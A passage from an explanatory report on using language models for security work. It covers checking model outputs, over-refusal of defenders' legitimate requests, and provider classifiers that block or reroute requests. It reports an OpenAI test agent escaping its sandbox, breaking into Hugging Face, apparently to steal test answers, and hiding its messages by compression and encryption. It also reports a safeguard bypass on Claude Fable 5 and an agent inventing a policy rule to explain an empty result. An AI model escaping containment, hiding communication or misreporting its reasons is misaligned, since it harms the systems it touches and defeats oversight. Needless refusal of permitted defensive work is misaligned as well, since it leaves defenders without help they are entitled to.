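| Removes 50% of false, none of real | 19.0 | 49.9 | 28% |
| Removes 90% of false, 5% of real | 18.1 | 10.0 | 64% |
| Removes 99% of false, 5% of real | 18.1 | 1.0 | 95% |

The check with the 64% result saves analysts about 90 false alarms a day but also closes about one real attack. If closing a false alarm gains 1 point and closing a real attack loses 999, the check gains about 90 points a day and loses about 950. Using it to close alerts is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed attack is less than roughly 95 times the benefit of closing a false alarm. A safer design moves alerts that fail the check to the bottom of the queue, where a person can still find them.

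Checking escalations also won't catch the real attack that the pipeline closed at the start, which is now one of about 9,880 closed alerts. Closed alerts are harder to check because a "harmless" verdict often contains nothing to run or look up.

### Running the exploit or the test

Checks are generally stronger when they depend less on a model's judgement. If a model claims that a program has a flaw, the strongest check is to trigger the flaw, because an invented flaw cannot be triggered, however convincing its description. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted many of these vulnerabilities. In the 2025 final, a system could prove a discovery by submitting an input that triggered the flaw when the organisers ran it.

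A reproducer can prove that a program misbehaves, but as the curl verdicts show, someone still has to decide whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. The AIxCC organisers had already decided this for the flaws they planted, whereas curl's maintainers have to decide it for every report. Stenberg complains about models that combine the library's options in sequences no real application is likely to use.

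A model can also write a bad reproducer, such as one that crashes because of an error in the reproducer's own code. A flaw may still exist if its reproducer fails, since the flaw may appear only with a different version or configuration. A pipeline should run reproducers on an isolated machine because they may do damage.

The equivalent test for a detection rule is to replay recorded traffic and see whether the rule matches the attack and ignores everything else. A reviewer in the study by Di Filippo and colleagues asked for a tool that could do this. The agent in that study tested only whether Snort accepted a rule, and Snort had accepted both the rule with the wrong port and the mislabelled file-sharing rule. Replay would probably have exposed the wrong port, but a rule could still pass if it matches only the recorded version of an attack, or if it raises hundreds of false alarms on a kind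 of traffic missing from the recording.

### Looking up identifiers

When a model's answer contains nothing to run, a program can still look up the names and numbers in it. CVE numbers have a public catalogue, packages have registries, and a company should have an inventory of its own machines. A lookup is most useful before the model answers, because it can then supply a missing fact as well as expose a false one.

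*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) measured how often models miss conflicts between requested network changes and existing security policies. The study assumes that the operator making the request is honest but doesn't know every rule. For example, an operator may ask to give the engineering department access to a server, unaware that a policy bars one group in the department from using it. Even fine-tuned models missed 35–48% of such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to trouble finding the relevant facts in a large description of the network, since the models could reason well enough once they had them. When the system had to retrieve the facts from a live record of the network before deciding, the miss rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. The requests were synthetic, though based on real network layouts.

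A lookup can confirm that a name exists, but not that it is the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examines packages suggested by coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier judged 179 of 823 suggestions to be hallucinated, yet about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. The most common was "pil", flagged 36 times, which the model suggested instead of Pillow. A registry lookup would have accepted it. The classifier flagged existing packages because their descriptions looked suspicious. Some may have been legitimate, such as Mozilla's "taskgraph", so the share of wrong but existing names is uncertain. A vulnerability report can contain the same kind of error if it cites a real CVE number that belongs to a different product.

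Lookups also reject true statements. Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared package names with saved lists and counted 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 as hallucinated. Of these, 189 were correct import names of real packages that are installed under different names. Another 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them. At least 17% of the mentions counted as hallucinated were therefore correct. A company that checks a model's claims against a machine inventory a few months out of date should expect similar mistakes.

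Some of this checking would exist anyway as a defence against attack. A team that lets its agents install only approved packages, for fear of malware, also stops them from installing invented ones. But neither a list of approved packages nor a filter for malicious instructions will catch a rule that monitors port 22 instead of 2222, so someone has to test whether the rule works.

### Matching quoted evidence to the log

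A pipeline can require the model to quote the log lines that support each claim, then search the original log for exactly those lines. This costs almost nothing and needs no second model. It catches evidence that the model made up, which a format check can't do. Suppose that the fifth call on an alert returns this verdict:

`{"verdict": "isolate host", "host": "10.4.7.23", "reason": "contacted a known malware server"}`

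Suppose a model returns valid JSON telling a program to disconnect the machine at 10.4.7.23, but no machine in the alert has that address. A format check accepts the output because every field has the right type. If the address belongs to another machine on the company's network, an inventory lookup won't catch the error either, and the program will disconnect the wrong computer. Comparing the address with the alert's own records exposes the error.

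The program needs to compare the detection rule with the description of the network and leave any exploit code out of the search. Otherwise, if the model copies a sample address from exploit code in the prompt into the rule, the program will find the address there and miss the error.

Exact matching can't establish that a quotation supports the conclusion. A model might accurately quote a log line about an administrator's midnight login and conclude that someone stole the password, but omit the next line, which shows that the login was part of scheduled maintenance. The report would still pass the check because every quotation in it appears in the log.

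### Asking the same question several times

When a claim can't be run, looked up or matched to a quotation, a pipeline can ask the model the same question several times, with randomness in its word choice switched on, and measure how much the answers disagree. A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai.

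Two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, so comparing the text directly would overstate the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The semantic entropy is then

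H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability of cluster C, and the sum is over all clusters. If the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the share of answers in each cluster can serve as an estimate of p(C).

Suppose that a pipeline asks ten times which program a suspicious script belongs to. Seven answers name the backup software, two name a monitoring tool and one names a game. The clusters have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives

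H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy here is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. A team could choose a cut-off by measuring the entropy of answers to past questions it knows the answers to, and send any question that scores above it to an analyst. An entropy of 0.80 doesn't establish that the seven answers are wrong, because the log may be ambiguous.

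A consistent error passes this check. If all ten answers name the backup software, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 whether or not the script belongs to the backup software. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, not falsehoods that a model has learned and repeats. A misleading log line could also cause the same error in all ten answers. Using different models for the ten answers only partly solves this, because different models can make the same error, as when five models from four companies all invented the same 104 package names.

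Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. Running each of the made-up company's 50,000 daily calls ten times would take 500,000 calls. Running only the final verdict on the 119 escalated alerts ten times would take about 1,200, which is manageable but leaves the closed alerts unchecked.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can read the first model's answer and decide whether to accept it. This is the most flexible check, because the second model can consider whether a quotation supports a conclusion or whether a detection rule is too broad, which exact matching and database lookups cannot do. It is also the weakest check, because the second model may be missing the same facts as the first, and models tend to favour long, fluent answers.

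Di Filippo and colleagues ran a tournament in which an OpenAI model chose the better of two detection rules, with 11 comparisons for each pair of models. Most models received similar scores, and using other OpenAI models as the judge made little difference. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to assess Snort rules with a language model. The judge ranked DeepSeek-R1 70B first, in agreement with the researchers' own statistics, but human reviewers rejected most of that model's rules. These results are compatible because the better of two rules can still be unusable. A team would therefore learn little from a ranking about whether a rule is fit for use.

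A judge adds the most when its mistakes differ from those of the checks before it. In the made-up company, a first check that removes 90% of false escalations leaves ten. A second check with the same removal rate and independent errors would leave one. If both checks fail on the same cases, all ten remain, and the second check may still discard some real attacks. The judge's errors are more likely to be independent if it receives the original log and the results of the database lookups, rather than only the first model's account of them.

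## When the model itself refuses legitimate security work

Like hallucination, refusal comes from a model's training, but developers put it there on purpose.

### How developers train refusal into a model

A base model will continue a request for ransomware much as it continues a request for a recipe. Developers add refusal in post-training, mostly with methods listed in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a polite refusal to working ransomware, the language model learns to refuse. In one variant, a language model compares the answers instead of people.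 In another, direct preference optimization, the developer trains the language model on the pairs without a scoring model.

After this training, the model has no rule to look up and has to generalise from examples to requests they didn't cover. The wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking, as with the question about how ransomware encrypts files. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be a routine test or the first step of a break-in.

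Researchers measured over-refusal before the current models existed. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known general benchmarks. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and its creators traced many false refusals to models reacting to individual words. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless. A third benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, measured false refusals on synthetic security tasks. None of the three used requests from people defending a live network.

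### The forms a refusal takes

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of refusal in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. A hard refusal is a flat "I can't help with that". A soft refusal deflects, for example by recommending a professional. Degraded assistance is an answer too general to use, such as advice to keep software up to date when an analyst asks how to remove a particular backdoor. A program can search for phrases typical of the first two forms, but a vague answer may contain none of them.

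Refusal rates depend heavily on which responses researchers count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, recorded direct or indirect refusals in 30.2% of trials. Including partial answers and replies that didn't address the prompt raised the figure to 47.3%. The rates may be quite different in security, but any single refusal rate there also depends on what researchers count.

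Models also give different reasons for refusing, and those reasons can be wrong. In tests by Jones and colleagues, one OpenAI model always returned the same one-sentence apology, while others cited American computer-crime law. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those in which the model says only that it lacks the tools it needs. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a case in which a tool returns an empty result with a success code, and the agent tells the user that a privacy or policy rule prevents an answer, although no such rule exists. A team that believed this explanation would rewrite its prompts when the real problem was a broken database query.

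### A study of 2,390 requests from defenders

Most of the evidence on refusals in defensive work comes from a study by Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. They collected 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so everyone asking for help was a legitimate defender. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

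| Conversations | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack terms / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With stated authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| Attack terms, with stated authorisation / without | 50.0% / 28.7% |

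Prompts that contained one of eleven attack terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. Prompts with statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were also refused more often, although one might expect the opposite.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that attack vocabulary drives refusal regardless of intent. The ranking of tasks by refusal rate only partly supports this. Malware analysis and log analysis fit, since the first involves a lot of attack vocabulary and the second involves little. But system hardening has the highest refusal rate, even though it mostly means changing settings to give an intruder fewer ways in.

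### Problems with the measurements

Campbell and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any one of a list of set phrases. Many of the phrases are reasonable, such as "I'm unable to", but the list also includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which are natural in a good answer about malware. A reply that explained how to find and remove potentially malicious processes would have counted as a refusal. This may have inflated the refusal rates for the tasks closest to attacks, although the same phrases would also be natural in log analysis, where the rate was zero.

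Three of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand. The phrase search had flagged 50% of these as refusals, whereas the human majority counted 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. These results don't show that the published rates are upper bounds, as the paper claims. The percentages imply that people confirmed 65 of the 100 flagged replies and found 5 refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. Unflagged replies are far more common in the full dataset, so even a low miss rate could add many refusals to the count. If the same error rates held there, about 189 of the 291 flagged replies would be real refusals, and the search would have missed another 105. The total of 294 would leave the overall rate almost unchanged, but about a third of the replies behind every breakdown would not be real refusals. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five misses.

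It is also unclear what the 12.2% includes. According to the paper, it combines hard refusals, soft refusals and degraded answers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), the company's post about the study, calls the same 12.2% "outright refusal" and says that degraded answers are additional. The published search phrases match neither description well. They pick up some soft refusals and warnings, so the figure covers more than outright refusals, but they would miss any vague answer that contains no warning or apology.

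The comparison of prompts with and without attack terms is also weak, because the paper didn't match the two groups in pairs, though it calls them "semantically equivalent". Students who wrote "payload" were probably asking for different things from students who didn't. An appendix presents a rewriting experiment as a test of whether attack terms cause refusals, but the published rewriting instruction is to keep those terms and remove only the statements of authorisation. The paper therefore shows only a correlation between attack terms and refusals.

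### Keywords or meaning

Another analysis in the paper complicates the keyword explanation. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A classifier that used only whether a prompt contained attack terms or stated authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827.

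The two results are compatible because few prompts contained an attack term. The published rates imply about 120, or 5% of the total. These prompts were refused nearly three times as often as the rest, but they account for only about 37 of the 291 refusals. The remaining 250 or so refusals were for prompts that contained none of the eleven words.

Campbell and colleagues infer that models have learned a region of meaning close to harmful requests, and that much defensive work falls inside it. They also found that refused prompts cluster, with 32.7% of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbours also refused, against 12.3% for other prompts. The inference is plausible and would explain why swapping a single word may not help. But embeddings also capture topic and style, and the classifier learned to predict matches with the search phrases. If good answers about malware often contain "potentially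 malicious", an embedding that captures the topic of malware will predict those false matches too.

### Refusals by newer models

Current models themselves seem to refuse much less. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten recent models 430 known vulnerabilities and asked them, in separate requests, to find and explain each flaw, to demonstrate it, and to write an exploit. The models had standing instructions to print a fixed marker whenever they declined for safety reasons, so the researchers could separate the models' own refusals from interventions by a provider's filter.

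Requests to the seven closed models, which customers can use only through a provider, led to 5,614 recorded refusals. Only 28 came from the models themselves, and the providers' filters or rerouting accounted for the other 99.5%. The filters may have stopped some requests that the models would have declined. Of the roughly 3,400 requests that the filters let through, the models declined 0.8%. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, declined 5 of 3,870 requests, even though a third of those requests were for exploits. Each request ran only once, and the marker for explicit refusals misses vague answers.

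Results for models from late 2025 and early 2026 are less consistent. Jones and colleagues asked eight models to test harmless practice pages that appeared under the web addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. The refusals depended on the address shown to the model rather than the machine behind it. Yet when the researchers used copies of real sites with realistic vulnerable pages added, six of the eight models refused in at most 5% of runs, and Sonnet 4.5 never refused. A refusal rate measured on one version of a task may therefore not hold for a version that looks slightly different.

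*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models received a task described as authorised penetration testing (a simulated attack with the owner's consent). The program running the test could restate the authorisation once near the start, and no refusal over the task's content persisted after that.

A model that doesn't visibly refuse might still hold back by producing weaker work. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested this with 30 small vulnerability tasks and pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of an official version and a derivative that third parties had altered to refuse less. The official Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 1 of 150 runs and its altered counterpart in 21, and none of these runs contained a visible refusal.

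David and Gervais don't attribute this gap to safety training, because their control tests suggest a cause other than quiet refusal. The altered Gemma models were also better at ordinary coding tasks, which gave them nothing to refuse. The altered versions of two other models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, did no better than the originals on security work, and the altered Llama often failed to use its tools correctly. Telling the official Gemma model that the work was local, defensive and authorised didn't help, and the model still failed all 50 runs on the subset of tasks where they varied the wording.

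### Whether it helps to state authorisation

The finding that authorisation backfires is based on a small part of the competition data. By the same arithmetic as before, only about 5–6% of the prompts stated authorisation, and the 50% refusal rate for those that also contained attack terms comes from about ten prompts. The list of authorising phrases includes "our network", "competition" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, could have counted as a claim of authorisation.

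The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it kept the tasks the same. When Campbell and colleagues had the authorisation removed from the prompts, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or by roughly ten prompts. But rewriting also changes other parts of a prompt. In the published example, a student asks for a tool that tries default passwords across a network, for a competition try-out, "to train our cyber athletes". The rewritten version still mentions a cybersecurity challenge, but it leaves out the athletes and has smoother sentences. A control group of prompts rewritten with the authorisation left in would have shown how much rewording alone reduces refusals.

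Kucherenko and colleagues tested refusals in criminal law with four small open models, which they ran on their own machine so that no provider's filter could interfere. They gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Both statements significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, while Qwen 3 hardly ever refused. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after these statements than after a prompt that told them to ignore their restrictions.

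The effect was less uniform on real court judgments. Adding the supreme-court statement raised Llama's refusal rate on English passages from 18.8% to 69.0%, but Gemma refused almost none with or without it. These models have at most about 8 billion parameters and were tested on legal rather than security tasks, but a team might choose models like them to keep sensitive evidence on its own machines.

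On larger current models the effect is mixed. Saebo and colleagues added four kinds of introduction to 50 of their tasks, including one from a security engineer and one from a penetration tester with written permission. Three of the five models they tested hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer of the safe requests, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, down from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. Since filters made nearly all the refusals in this benchmark, these changes probably reflect the filters more than the models.

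### The case for caution

A sentence in a prompt is poor evidence of permission, because anyone can type it. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs that criminals left behind, reports that a plain, unverified claim of permission was often enough to get help. Models that trust such claims will therefore help some criminals, but the logs can't be used to estimate how often the claims fail in general, because they come only from people careless enough to leave them behind.

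It can be rational to distrust a claim of authorisation even when most people who make it are honest. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 security requests come from criminals, and that 20% of the criminals claim authorisation, compared with 5% of legitimate users. The 5% is roughly the share in the competition data, but the 20% is invented. On these figures, 20 criminals and 495 legitimate users make the claim. Criminals make up 3.9% of this group, compared with 1% of everyone, so the claim is weak evidence of bad intent. A model that refused everyone who made it would turn away about 25 honest people for each criminal. If legitimate users were more likely than criminals to make the claim, it would be evidence of good intent instead.

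Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a similar association, because false claims of authorisation are common in attempts to get around safety training. They regard this as a failure to take authorisation seriously. Jones and colleagues are more sympathetic to the model, since an agent can't reliably verify what a user tells it. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos sees no easy way to support legitimate testers while keeping criminals out, but he says a team in the middle of an incident can't have a model refuse its requests.

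A refusal prevents less harm if the criminal can use another model. Cisco Talos saw one criminal switch to an unrestricted model, which completed the task. A security team may have fewer alternatives if its employer has approved only one provider. The strongest reason to refuse anyway is that some requests would save a criminal a lot of work, and not every criminal can find or run a substitute model.

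Basing refusals on what the answer would enable reduces reliance on the user's word. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes five considerations: how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it. Under such a scheme, a model could explain to anyone how a known piece of ransomware encrypts files, because defenders often need the explanation and it adds little to what an attacker already has. Requests for a working exploit are harder to settle this way, so for those a provider would do better to verify the customer's identity outside the prompt.

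### Why an agent suffers more than an analyst

An analyst who meets a refusal can reword the question, try another model or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent loses these options and may leave a system exposed while reporting the task as complete. They didn't measure this, since their data are single questions from people. Their claim that agents can't retry is too strong, because the program in the 400-run penetration-testing study restated the authorisation automatically. But such a retry works only if someone has built it and the program can recognise a refusal.

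Some research on agents makes it plausible that a refusal could go unnoticed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites findings that tool failures are usually silent and that agents treat an empty result as data. Suppose one model examines a file for another, and the program between them keeps only the list of suspicious features. A refusal contains no such list, so the second model receives an empty one and may conclude that the file is clean.

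Testing a model in a chat window may not show how it behaves as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models often refused an unsafe request in text but carried it out when they had tools. In some cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The study concerned harmful requests, and the gap may differ for legitimate ones. Still, a team that wants to know how often its agent refuses needs to test the agent with its real tools and instructions.

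A pipeline's standing instructions usually describe the agent's role. If they say "you are an authorised security analyst", every call includes a statement of authorisation, whereas only about one in twenty competition prompts included one. If the model refuses more often when it reads such a statement, every call is affected. Running the same past alerts with and without the sentence would show whether it does.

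In the made-up company, the fourth call on each alert examines the suspicious file, so it is the most likely to be refused. At the competition's refusal rate for malware analysis, the model would decline to examine the file in about seven of the day's 20 real attacks. At the 0.8% rate for current closed models after filtering, this would happen about once every six days. The fifth call must then base its verdict on the remaining evidence, and the verdict doesn't show that the file went unexamined.

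## When a provider's classifier blocks or reroutes a request

When a current closed model appears to refuse a security request, the provider's filter is usually responsible, as the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues showed.

### Where a block can happen

Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* covers six Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose classifiers can decline a request. A classifier can decline before the model writes anything or stop it partway through its answer. Many programs stream answers, receiving them piece by piece as the model writes, so a program may already have used part of an answer when the block arrives. Anthropic tells developers to discard any such text as incomplete.

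If a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, the input must have triggered the block. In an agent, the input includes log lines, scripts and search results from earlier steps as well as the analyst's question. If the block comes partway through the answer, either the input or the answer may have triggered it. For example, an analyst might ask the harmless question of what a script does, but if the script is a password stealer, a good answer explains how to steal passwords.

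Blocks tend to persist within a conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a program must remove or reword the turn that triggered the block, or clear the history, or the refusals will continue. Suppose the tenth of an agent's forty searches in an investigation returns the attacker's script. If the classifier blocks the next request because of that script, it will probably block every later request that contains it. Deleting the script lets the agent continue, but without what was probably the most important evidence.

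### What the calling program receives

A blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. If the block comes before any output, the important fields look like this:

`{"content": [], "stop_reason": "refusal", "stop_details": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}}`

The details also include a short explanation for people to read. Anthropic may change its wording at any time, so a program shouldn't search it for particular phrases. The category is null when a block doesn't belong to any named category. A program that recognises blocks by their category would miss these, so Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason instead.

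The effect of a block depends on how the team wrote the calling program. Many programs read the first piece of text in the reply. If the content is empty, the program usually crashes, which is inconvenient but visible. If the block comes partway through an answer, the reply may contain some text, and the same program will treat it as the full answer. In the made-up company, the fourth call on an alert might ask for every address that a malicious script contacts. If the script contacts eight addresses and the block comes after the third, the pipeline could add three to its blocklist and leave five open.

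Two of Anthropic's other services make a block easier to miss. When customers submit a large batch of requests to process together, for example to triage a night's alerts, a blocked request comes back with the result "succeeded". In Managed Agents, a service for running agents, a block ends the agent's turn and leaves the session idle. The turn's stop reason can be "end_turn", the value for an ordinary finished answer, so Anthropic tells developers to check a second field.

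A dashboard that counts HTTP errors won't show any of these blocks. Automatically retrying the same request on the same model usually produces another refusal, and each attempt counts against the customer's rate limit. On a busy day, retries could use up capacity that other alerts need.

If the customer has set up a fallback, another Claude model answers the blocked request, and the reply normally ends like any other. A field in the reply identifies the model that wrote it, but a pipeline that ignores this field may attribute a weaker model's malware analysis to the stronger one. This error also distorts any later comparison of the two models, because the weaker one will have handled the requests that the classifier flagged.

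These formats are specific to Anthropic. A pipeline that calls several providers needs a separate check for each, since another provider may use a different field or return an error.

### The five categories and who pays for a block

Anthropic currently names five categories. It treats blocks before any output differently from one category to another when it bills customers:

| Category | Suspected use | Billed if blocked before any output |
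| --- | --- | --- |
| cyber | Cyber harm, such as developing malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger the "cyber" category. Security pipelines can trigger other categories too, the least obvious being "reasoning_extraction". Developers often ask for a JSON verdict with a field for the model's reasoning, so that an analyst can see how the model reached it. Anthropic lists this kind of field as a common cause of blocks, whether the instruction is in the prompt or in a tool description. Asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence is fine. A team that sees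 blocks on harmless alerts should check the category before assuming the attack text caused them.

The billing rule is also a clue to how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic charges for some blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges only in the three categories where it measured few false positives, and "cyber" isn't one of them. This suggests that Anthropic knows its "cyber" classifiers stop a substantial number of legitimate requests and doesn't want to charge customers for them.

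The rule doesn't reveal the false positive rate, however, because the volume of false positives also depends on how many legitimate requests customers send. Suppose customers send a million legitimate security requests and the classifier blocks 1% of them, producing 10,000 false positives. If they also send 20,000 legitimate biology requests and the classifier blocks 10%, that produces only 2,000, even though a legitimate biology request is ten times as likely to be blocked. Anthropic may change the list as it refines its safeguards, so a decision to start charging for "cyber" blocks would suggest that false positives had fallen.

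### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's chatbot would send queries about cybersecurity or biology to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

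Security researchers were complaining by the next day. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related" and gave reading a blog post as an example. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, reports false positives on requests for secure code. These errors are especially unfortunate because secure code gives attackers fewer vulnerabilities to find. Outside security, an immunologist says in IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards.

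Users could only guess at the cause. Matt Suiche, a veteran security researcher, thought the classifier reacted to keywords, because any cybersecurity term seemed to trigger it. Others suspected that it also used the conversation history and the user's profile. Anthropic's current advice to reset a conversation after a block is consistent with their guess about the history. Suiche's guess is harder to assess, because users would see much the same behaviour if the classifier recognised security topics from the meaning of a request.

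These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post them, so they can't establish a false positive rate. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the fallback, but that figure includes sessions the safeguards were right to flag. It also covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security.

According to Bai, Anthropic said that it had deliberately tuned the filters to be conservative, that they were still stricter than ideal, and that it would narrow them as soon as possible. It was cautious because the model was so capable. Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic had originally considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so much better at finding software vulnerabilities. Bai adds that, in tests with partner organisations, one such model had found more than 23,000 critical vulnerabilities in major code repositories.

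A narrower filter would also have to distinguish attack from defence, which often look alike. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to a US government order and the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic said the researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Many security teams want a model to do the same for their own software. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many legitimate requests the classifier also blocks.

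Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with safeguards that lowered the quality of answers, without notifying users, when a request appeared to concern the development of advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Bai. After an outcry, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason (Willison, 2026).

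This restriction was aimed at work such as building systems to train large language models, so few security pipelines would have triggered it. But it was worse for reliability than an ordinary block, because the reply had no refusal label and didn't name a substitute model. A customer could have noticed the problem only by testing the quality of the answers.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

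The best-documented case of blocks during a real incident comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test.

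Hugging Face already used language models to triage alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this triage correlated the signals that exposed the intrusion. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), apparently describes detection less favourably. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary by the Italian technology company noze, several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face didn't raise the alerts' priority as it should have. As a result, nobody put the signals together while the attack was in progress.

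The two accounts are compatible if the triage made the connection late. The agent was busiest on July 11, a Saturday, when it took 7,677 of its roughly 17,600 known actions. This part of the response could go wrong without a classifier blocking anything, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The blocks came while Hugging Face was investigating the attack. During its response, the team had retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside server that the agent was using as a base. The team needed to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The log contained more than 17,000 events, according to the disclosure. At one minute per event, a person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read them all once, so the team turned to agents built on language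 models.

Hugging Face started with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control the compromised machines. Hugging Face attributes this to the guardrails' inability to tell an incident responder from an attacker.

The disclosure doesn't name the models. According to noze, the later timeline identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable and includes a complaint that their guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* gives the same two names. If the Opus model was Opus 4.8, which handled Fable 5's flagged security requests, rerouting could not have solved the problem.

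Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own servers. According to noze, Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The agent had hidden its messages by splitting them, compressing them and scrambling them with a key. GLM-5.2 helped reverse these steps, decoded the hidden programs and built a tool for examining the log.

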